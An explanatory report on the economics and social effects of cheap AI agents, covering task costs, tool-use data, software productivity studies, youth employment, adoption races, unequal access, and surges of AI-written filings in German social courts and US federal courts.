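# Cheap, widely available AI agents: their effects on society and their misuse by non-state actors

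## What changes when AI agents become cheap and common

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as a browser, program code or a payment account. It is built on a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and replies to text with text. The first general-purpose agents appeared in 2023 and seldom finished the tasks users gave them. By 2026 companies were selling far better ones to the public, and anyone with a rented server could run one without a company's permission.

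Cheap agents raise concerns about how their widespread lawful use affects economies, public offices and shared systems, and about what criminals, extremists and terrorists can do with the same technology. Both concerns stem from the falling cost of completing tasks with many steps.

### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot gives its user text to act on, while an agent takes some of the action itself. To return a pair of shoes, for example, an agent can find the receipt in the user's email, fill in the return form and book the pickup. Google used this example in May 2024 to preview its plans for agents.

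*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) takes that example from the industry's own announcements. The report, on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists four properties that systems have to varying degrees, with no fixed line between agents and other systems. A system is more agentic the more complex its goal, the more open-ended its environment, the more it plans and adapts without step-by-step instructions, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person who acts. By this standard, a system that carries out a whole intrusion on one instruction is highly agentic, while a chatbot that suggests tactics to a hacker is barely so. An earlier OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023), gives nearly the same list.

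A fairly simple program, which developers call scaffolding, turns a model into an agent. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt containing the goal and a list of the available tools. It converts the model's reply into a command, such as opening a page or running code, and sends the result back to the model in the next prompt. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck.

Early agents mostly got stuck because errors compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, and no failed step gets a second try, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so a modest gain in per-step reliability can make a useless agent useful. Participants at the 2024 workshop asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, and it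 reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. By early 2026, the better agents could keep track of their progress through long research workflows, according to Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

### What "cheap" means

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. The cost of a task is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. Prices differ widely between models. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on brain-wave recordings, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. It lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at $0.435 and $0.87, so GPT-5.6 Sol's output costs about 34 times as much.

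"Cheap" can mean a low price per token or a low price per completed task, and the two have moved differently.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts 21,024 posted token prices for capability, so its index compares models of equal ability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, though the estimate is uncertain (roughly 10% to 59%). The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, but the adjusted price fell because buyers got more capability for it. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

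The price of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses, and agents use many. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agentic coding cost far more than chatting about code, mainly because the scaffolding repeatedly feeds the accumulated record of the work back into the model. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens and the whole record goes back every time, the model processes 420,000 input tokens to deal with 40,000 tokens of material. Costs also varied considerably between runs of the same problem, most of all on expensive problems, which makes it hard to quote a price in advance.

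However, newer models can reach the same result at lower cost. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting used about 5 million to get the same score. Each token from the newer model cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Emberson and Roodman, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that it fell about thirteenfold a year.

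Those rates hold for a buyer who wants a fixed standard of work and will switch to whichever model meets it most cheaply. For a buyer who always wants the strongest model, costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models became larger and wrote much more per answer. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a narrow test on analog circuits, shows both trends. The cost of reaching a given score fell sharply, but the cost of a fully correct answer to any one question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu could not determine whether the cost per task rose or fell across the market as a whole. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and a revision of the paper withdraws the per-task decline reported in its first version.

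The evidence suggests that the price of completing a routine task is falling steeply, by several-fold a year, but it does not suggest the same for the hardest tasks. Length alone does not seem to make tasks unaffordable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that when agents succeed, their cost relative to a human's does not rise with the length of the task. However, this may be because agents succeed only at the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

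### Who can get one

Most people use agents through the apps and websites of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Software developers use the same models through a programming interface, which lets their programs send prompts and receive answers for a price per token. Either way, the company runs the model and can watch for abuse and close accounts.

Once a company releases an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, anyone can download, run and alter them without the company's involvement, and the company cannot recall them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the open release of models with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

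How much capability this route makes available depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general capability index at four months for the period since January 2026, up from three in its October 2025 estimate. The lag is longer in computer security. AISI's estimate in the summer of 2026 was four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The newest estimate, dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months, for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. These estimates come from different tests, so comparing them cannot establish whether the gap is closing, but all are well under a year. This gap is the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before a new capability is available to everyone.

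There is also more hardware to run agents on. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents is growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

### What people use agents for

Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, studied this question by examining the tools that agents use. Most large developers of agents support a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, in which small programs called servers each offer agents one or more tools. Stein collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 servers, dating from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model classified the tools, and human experts checked a sample. For the 3,854 servers with download records, Stein used downloads as a proxy for use.

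Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Stein also sorted tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyze it, and action tools. Action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending a message or moving money. They rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, mainly because of general tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, and finance is the main exception.

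Stein's data count installations, and Stein could not observe whether anyone then used the tools. The data also miss tools built into consumer apps, which users don't download separately. The sample leans toward programmers as well. Software tools made up 90% of the download data but about 80% on a registry that counts uses. The shift toward action tools is large enough to hold despite these weaknesses, but the exact shares may be wrong. Developers can also adopt tools before the public does. An unofficial calendar tool for agents appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI built equivalents into their products in April and August 2025.

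### When an act becomes worth doing

A simple rule connects the price of a task with how many people attempt it. A person acts when

*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the act succeeds, *b* is the benefit to that person if it does, and *c* is everything the attempt costs, including time, money and the risk of punishment.

A traveler with a 30% chance of winning a 200-dollar claim against an airline can expect 60 dollars from it on average. Collecting the receipts, writing the letter and chasing the reply would take 75 dollars of the traveler's time, so the traveler doesn't file. An agent that costs 2 dollars a run and produces a usable claim half the time lowers the average cost to 4 dollars. The traveler now files, with an expected gain of 56 dollars.

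Cheaper filing lowers the chance of success a claim needs to be worth filing, which is the cost *c* divided by the payoff *b*, without making the claim itself any stronger. When filing costs 75 dollars, a 200-dollar claim needs a chance above 37.5%. At 4 dollars, it needs a chance above 2%. Every 200-dollar claim with a chance between those figures becomes worth filing, and the number of such claims depends on how many people had weak or middling claims they had not filed. An agent may also raise the chance of success, *p*, by writing a better letter. For a person who lacked the skill to file at any price, the agent makes *c* finite for the first time. This is one form of uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with AI compared with the same person using other available means.

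The rule is a simplification. People ignore small gains, and the cost *c* should include the time spent checking an agent's work. The benefit *b* is hard to put in dollars for someone who acts out of conviction.

The inequality does not include harm to others, so cheaper agents make it worthwhile to file invented claims as well as honest ones, and to send fraudulent messages to strangers. Shavit and colleagues point out that human monitoring of cyberattacks is feasible only because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. The labor required has limited many kinds of wrongdoing, and agents remove some of that labor. They do less to reduce the fear of prison, so we should expect the largest change in offenses that were tedious and seldom punished. Developers use safeguards to try to raise *c* only for harmful requests, which is difficult when those requests involve the same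 steps that honest users need, such as finding an address or writing a persuasive letter.

The expected harm from such acts is the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity of a success. The same expected harm can come from frequent small losses or rare large ones. If a million attempts a year succeed one time in a thousand and cost each victim 500 dollars, the loss is 500,000 dollars, spread over a thousand people, and it appears in the crime figures every year. Ten attempts a year with the same success rate, each of which would do 50 million dollars of damage if it succeeded, have the same expected loss, but in about 99 years out of 100 none succeeds. Frequent small losses leave a record to learn from, but rare large ones leave almost no record until one occurs, which makes a small rise in their attempt rate or success rate very hard to detect.

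Much of the concern about both kinds centers on non-state actors, people or groups who act outside any government. They include criminals, extremists, terrorist groups, hacktivists (who break into or disrupt computer systems for a political cause), firms for hire and lone individuals. Some cases are borderline, such as a private firm that breaks into computers under a government contract. Governments already employ staff and specialists, so the cheap labor and skill that agents provide should matter less to them than to a gang of five or a person working alone.

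### Four effects foreseen in 2023

Shavit and colleagues set out an early version of the whole question. Besides the harm that a single faulty agent can do, they described four effects that arise when many people use agents at once:

- Adoption races. Firms hurry agents into service because they believe that competitors have done so. The authors imagine agents that write code quickly and now and then leave a serious security flaw in it. Each firm would prefer to go slower, and all of them end up exposed.
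- Labor displacement. Agents can take over work that was too irregular for earlier software. Some workers lose their jobs or their bargaining power, while others, and some small firms, gain skills that they could not previously afford.
- Shifting offense-defense balances. The balance is what attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. If agents automate attacks more readily than monitoring and response, defenders lose ground; if the reverse holds, they gain.
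- Correlated failures. Many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as similar training data. A lender whose chatbot fails on 1% of applications can keep a few staff to handle them, and those few cannot cope on the day when it fails on all of them.

These are predictions, made without data on agents in wide use and when the best models could complete only a limited range of real tasks. They leave open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The list also omits the airlines, courts and public offices that must read claims like the traveler's, and their work does not get easier just because claims are easier to send.

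## How agents raise output, and why the gains spread slowly

Agents can raise output by doing tasks that people would otherwise do, by supplying expertise that people lack, and by reducing the time and money spent dealing with other people and firms. The gains on single tasks are often large, but the gains in a firm's sales or a country's income are smaller, mainly because most work includes steps that agents do not speed up.

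### Three routes to higher output

Agents raise output most directly by doing a piece of work, such as writing code or reconciling invoices, faster or more cheaply than a person. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, report that most earlier studies of generative AI found gains of 15–50% on the tasks they tested. Most of those studies tested autocomplete tools and chatbots, not agents.

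Agents also let people draw on expertise they could not afford to hire. A family that buys a house once in ten years may face a seller's broker who closes deals all year, and an agent with a frequent buyer's knowledge would narrow that gap. In several workplace studies, AI tools helped the least experienced staff most. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that this pattern will carry over to agents, because the staff in those studies kept control of the task, while agents can run a whole workflow with little human input.

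*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is about the cost of dealing with others. Its title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets shapes how firms organize themselves. A company employs a bookkeeper because finding, vetting and contracting with a new one every week would cost more than it saved. These transaction costs come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers. Much of this is human labor that an agent could do for the small price of computing. For example, an agent can ask fifty suppliers for quotes at once, or start bargaining over a summer rental eighteen months ahead. If transaction costs fall far enough, firms will buy more from outside and make less themselves. Some deals that were not worth making before will also become worthwhile, as the traveler's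 airline claim did.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already pay intermediaries or use matching platforms, as in real estate, job search and freelance hiring. They also expect agents to do better where the user's wishes are simple. An agent can represent a home seller more easily than a buyer, for example, because the seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer weighs the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, many of them hard to put into words.

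This argument is mostly theoretical, and the paper leaves the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers because it also made searching easier, but it largely did not. Agents also make applications and offers easy to produce, and the volume can overwhelm the people who must read them.

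### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a share *s* of the work in a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *s*) for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* for the faster part. The whole job therefore runs

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 10, the new time is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the gain is 1.56 times. An agent that did its 40% instantly would raise the gain only to 1.67 times, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

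Making an agent faster at steps it already handles therefore adds little after a while. Going from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100 raises the gain in this example from 1.56 to 1.66. Extending the agent to more steps adds much more. If it handled 80% of the work at ten times the old speed, the gain would be 3.57.

The formula assumes that a job needs its parts in fixed proportions, so that twice as much code is useless without twice as much checking. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the proportions are fixed. At an elasticity of one, extra work on the fast part could make up for some of the slow part, and doing the same 40% of the work ten times as fast would multiply output by about 2.5. The closer the elasticity is to zero, the better the formula describes real work.

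### Two tests in software

Software is a good place to check whether agents raise output, because developers adopted agents early and the stages of their work leave records. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, asks colleagues to review and accept them through a pull request, and publishes a version for users as a release.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, using public activity and internal Microsoft usage records. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were using it privately. The increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were as follows.

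| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools together, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Agents write wordy code, so lines of code are a poor measure of output, but the gain also falls steeply between commits and releases. The authors estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions. By the formula, commits at 2.8 times the old rate and releases at 1.3 times would fit a job in which agents sped up about 36% of the work. The elasticity comes from a very simplified model fitted only to the autocomplete results. That model predicts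 too few pull requests for agents, apparently because agents also do some of the work at the later stages.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat on both the Apple and Google stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no more time and attention to give to new apps, and these data don't show which. Ratings and downloads also don't count software that companies write for their own use.

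In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one mid-sized company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per person within a year. The company placed no limit on what they could spend on the tools. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests written per month rose from 21.2 before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

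AI may not have caused all of that rise, because other things changed at the company over the same months. The authors' main estimate, a gain of 1.46 times, compares the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same that month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. The authors think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, even at a company well placed to benefit.

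The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer repositories also use newer technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, a bank or insurer that runs on decades-old systems should probably not expect a 44% gain.

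The company also changed how it checked code. The load per reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. In the formula's terms, the company raised *s* by automating part of code review, which would otherwise have held it back. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss undiscovered flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

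### From one firm to the whole economy

Measured gains from AI are modest even though many firms now use it. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026, and 67% of them used AI at least several times a week. Large firms are overrepresented in the sample, so the figure is probably too high for German business as a whole.

Evidence on what firms earn from AI is weaker. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews a study that found higher productivity among German firms using AI, and another that found faster growth among firms that hired people with AI skills, especially larger firms. Well-run firms may adopt new tools sooner, so these links do not establish that AI caused the differences. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer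 per month in nine months, and the study did not measure what the additional code was worth. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues in favor of investing in AI that a firm can widen its margins by taking customers from slower competitors, even if the economy as a whole gains little. Adding up the profits that successful adopters report would therefore overstate the total gain.

Economists also estimate the total by multiplying the share of the economy's output that comes from the affected tasks by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by about 0.75%. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He also gave a lower figure, 0.53%, because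 he expects AI to take over easy-to-learn tasks first and later tasks to yield smaller gains.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, estimated that AI would add 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares this estimate with Acemoglu's. Compounded over ten years, Aghion and Bunel's range comes to about 7% to 14%, at least ten times Acemoglu's figure. Estimates still differ widely. The same 2026 paper uses a gain of only 0.265% over a decade for its cautious scenario, while some recent growth models allow for explosive growth.

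The estimates differ mainly on how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* argues that Acemoglu's figure covers only the technology of the time and leaves out later improvements. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the range to different assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how much those tasks depend on others, how fast firms adopt AI and reorganize, and whether AI speeds up invention itself. It also describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on retraining and reorganizing, which official statistics barely count as investment, and the measured gains come later.

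Longer-run models differ on the same point. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but slowly improving human labor holds back growth because tasks cannot easily replace one another. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. In the formula, the drag in Jones and Tonetti's model comes from the remaining share, 1 − *s*, which shrinks quickly in the case Davidson and colleagues describe.

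The recent history of software development partly supports the critics of a fixed task list. Between 2022 and 2026, AI tools went from completing lines of code to writing and reviewing whole pull requests, so a list of automatable tasks that was right in 2022 would have been out of date by 2026. Acemoglu's figure is therefore hard to defend as a ten-year forecast. But this does not justify the high figures, because software development has changed faster than most work and people still did not use more software.

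### Jobs

If agents do more of the work, firms may hire fewer people, or they may hire more if lower costs bring in enough new business. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement, but they did find a gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while it rose by about 10% among people of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

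Young workers' employment fell in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, but held steady or grew where AI mostly assists people. The gap remains after excluding technology firms and adjusting for interest rates and remote work, the main rival explanations.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the authors' summary of their revised paper, lists reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022, which is early for AI to have been the only cause.

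Other researchers find much smaller effects on early-career workers. Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens once they account for remote work, because the occupations exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Ando and colleagues studied job advertisements from 110 economies and found that postings fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

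The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause of the weak job market. That is a fair argument about the market as a whole, but a general slowdown could easily hide a smaller AI effect in a few occupations. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that unemployment in June 2026 was 5.7% among recent graduates and 4.1% among all workers, a gap that could have more than one cause.

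The findings of Fairlie and Wu and of Brynjolfsson and colleagues can both be true because they measure different things. If a graduate cannot find a programming job and becomes a site manager instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment does not rise. The current evidence is more consistent with a shift in where young people find work than with a general loss of jobs, and it does not establish how much of that shift AI caused.

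German managers expect the shift to continue. Those surveyed by Rost and Stephany expected AI to reduce hiring at every level over the next two years, with a larger drop for beginners. The researchers then described to each manager a lasting need for extra capacity, with the work randomly described as either standardized or requiring judgment. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgment, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The study measured stated intentions, not hiring decisions. If firms act on them, beginners will lose the simple work through which they have traditionally learned to do harder work, and firms may later run short of experienced staff.

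### Adoption races

A small example shows why firms enter the adoption races that Shavit and colleagues foresaw. Suppose two firms must each decide whether to spend three months testing an agent. If both test, each earns 10. If only one tests, it earns 5, while the other earns 12 by reaching customers first. If neither tests, each earns 8 after losses from failures.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
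|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 10 | 5 |
| Firm skips testing | 12 | 8 |

The figures are the firm's own earnings. A firm earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, so both firms skip them and earn 8 each instead of the 10 they would earn if both tested. Customers may also suffer losses that the figures don't include. A penalty of 4 for deploying an untested agent would make testing the better choice. Skipping would then earn 8 if the rival tests and 4 if it doesn't, which is less than testing earns in either case.

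The strength of the pull depends on how much a late starter loses. He and colleagues found that developers' gains grew with accumulated use, reaching 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. If practice produces that growth, a firm that spends three months testing will stay three months behind. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted an agent within three weeks of its release. They found that gains rose when better models came out, and they credit the models more than practice. If they are right, a late starter gets most of the benefit on the first day and loses much less by waiting than managers may fear. He and colleagues could not tell from their data whether practice or better models caused the growth.

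There are signs of pressure to adopt AI. He and colleagues mention that the online retailer Shopify now expects every employee to use AI effectively, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Human checking is also sometimes light. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. This evidence does not establish that fear of competitors led firms to check less.

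### Unequal access to agents

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise because people have unequal access to agents. They separate three sources of difference:

- Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. This depends on price, law, internet access, language and know-how.
- Quality covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools and databases it can reach, and how it tends to behave, for instance how hard it bargains.
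- Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once.

Falling prices do the most to make agents widely available. Companies can afford to give away a basic agent to attract users, and people need less training to use an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language than they needed for older software. The quality of the agents people use will probably stay uneven, because firms charge more for their best models and because an agent's usefulness depends on access to systems that banks, software platforms and cloud companies control. Open-weight models favor those who can already afford the computers and engineers needed to run them.

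The gap in quantity is the hardest to close, because the number of agents someone can run grows directly with their money. At 2 dollars a run, a tenant can afford one agent to contest a rent increase, and a large landlord can afford a thousand to defend its increases. Several modest agents can sometimes outperform one excellent agent, although Sharp and colleagues note that returns fall quickly when the agents are much alike. The number of agents matters most in contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and much less to someone who needs a form filled in correctly once.

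Equal access to agents would not produce equal gains either. Demirer and colleagues found that agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Because the least active started from an average of 0.4 commits a week and the most active from 20.7, the first group added about one commit a week and the second about thirteen. Commits don't measure skill or income, but the example shows how a tool can give the least active people the largest percentage gains and still widen the absolute gap.

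Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from those that a shopping or job site provides, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend out. A site's own agent is easy to use and knows the site well, but it may steer users toward whatever the site prefers to sell. Sites could also block or slow outside agents. People who cannot pay for an independent agent would then have to shop through the seller's agent.

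## When cheap requests overload institutions

Courts, benefit offices and regulators seldom limit how many people can apply to them. They have mostly relied on the effort of applying to keep numbers down. When AI does that work, more people apply and their applications grow longer, but the same number of officials must read them.

### How effort rationed demand

Scholars of public administration call this effort administrative burden and divide it into three kinds. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a benefit exists and who qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and deadlines. Psychological costs are the strain of dealing with officials repeatedly. An agent can reduce all three by reading the rules, filling in the form and following up on the application. Since people act when *p* × *b* exceeds *c*, a lower *c* brings in people who previously would not have applied.

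Simpler technology has already increased requests to governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a Boston app for requesting city services that raised reports by 33%. Some budgets also assume that not everyone who is eligible for a service will use it. The British department that pays benefits, for example, bases its spending plans on past take-up. If agents helped all the remaining eligible people claim, the department could run short of money as well as staff.

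### Surges in 84 government services

Schmitz and colleagues say agentic flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a service, and this surge substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most now have tools such as web search.

They searched the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries, from Estonia and Brazil to Japan and the United States. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that AI might have affected. Further model calls gathered evidence on 2,210 of them, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. A case stayed in the dataset only if it met three conditions:

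- AI could plausibly make requests to that service cheaper.
- Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met the conditions, fewer than one in twenty of the candidates. Officials asserted that AI was involved in 58 of them, while in the other 26 only outside sources did. Courts and legal services accounted for the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9). Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42.

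In 87% of the cases, the strain came from easily produced, legally sophisticated text. Typically a chatbot wrote a complaint or a claim, and a person submitted it by hand. The study found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own on a large scale. This may be partly because officials are less likely to notice them. A judge can recognize machine prose in a 90-page letter, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

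The method cannot establish that AI caused the flooding. The researchers collected only cases where flooding occurred, so the dataset cannot show how common it is. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to make the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, but officials read the same news about AI, so their judgments are not fully independent.

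One of the 84 cases concerns Australia's freedom-of-information law, which lets the public ask for government documents. A one-sentence request can oblige officials to search years of records. The government considered bringing back fees for requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions. Opposition and crossbench politicians called its changes to the law undemocratic. The paper does not estimate how many requests AI produced.

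The more serious cases share two features. A successful request is worth money to the applicant or forces officials to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of applying, not the rules, used to limit demand. Examples include Dutch objections to property valuations, British civil claims, and lawsuits in Germany's social courts.

### Germany's social courts

Social courts hear disputes about unemployment benefit, health insurance and other social payments. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, said in the taz interview *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen* that these courts are so exposed to AI-generated filings because claimants pay almost no court fees, need no lawyer and do not pay the other side's costs if they lose. Lawyers are also scarce in this poorly paid field. One claimant had asked 25 lawyers, and none would take the case.

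Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* reports a judges' survey in which ordinary lawsuits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%. The increase then sped up. According to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026), urgent applications in Lower Saxony rose from 1,495 in the first half of 2025 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, and lawsuits rose from 11,685 to 14,120. The combined number of cases rose by 31%.

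The filings also take longer to read. Hamburg's justice senator told ministers from the other states that courts now receive AI-written applications of 80 pages where one or two would have been enough, according to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*. Judges must check all of it, including citations of rulings that do not exist. Urgent applications take priority, so ordinary lawsuits wait longer.

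Nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused. The vice-president of Lower Saxony's higher social court attributes most of it to AI. But claimants seldom declare that they used AI, so courts rely on their judges' experience, as Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Another possible explanation, from groups that advise claimants, is that job centers, the offices that pay basic income support, have become much harsher. From January to July 2026, urgent court cases against job centers rose by 125%, according to Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026).

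Harsher job centers cannot explain all of the increase, because disputes over other payments rose too. In the third quarter of 2026, new cases in Bavaria rose by 55% for basic income support and 37% for health insurance, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI*. Rising insurance contributions may explain part of the increase in health insurance cases. AI is probably a major cause, but the available figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI and how much to the policy changes.

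### Americans who sue without a lawyer

The United States has better data. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when people without lawyers filed 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the additional filers are probably new to the courts.

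The growth came in cases that depend on a well-written account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need long expert work. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 filed before the release of modern chatbots, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect, since everyone gained access to chatbots at once and there was no comparison group.

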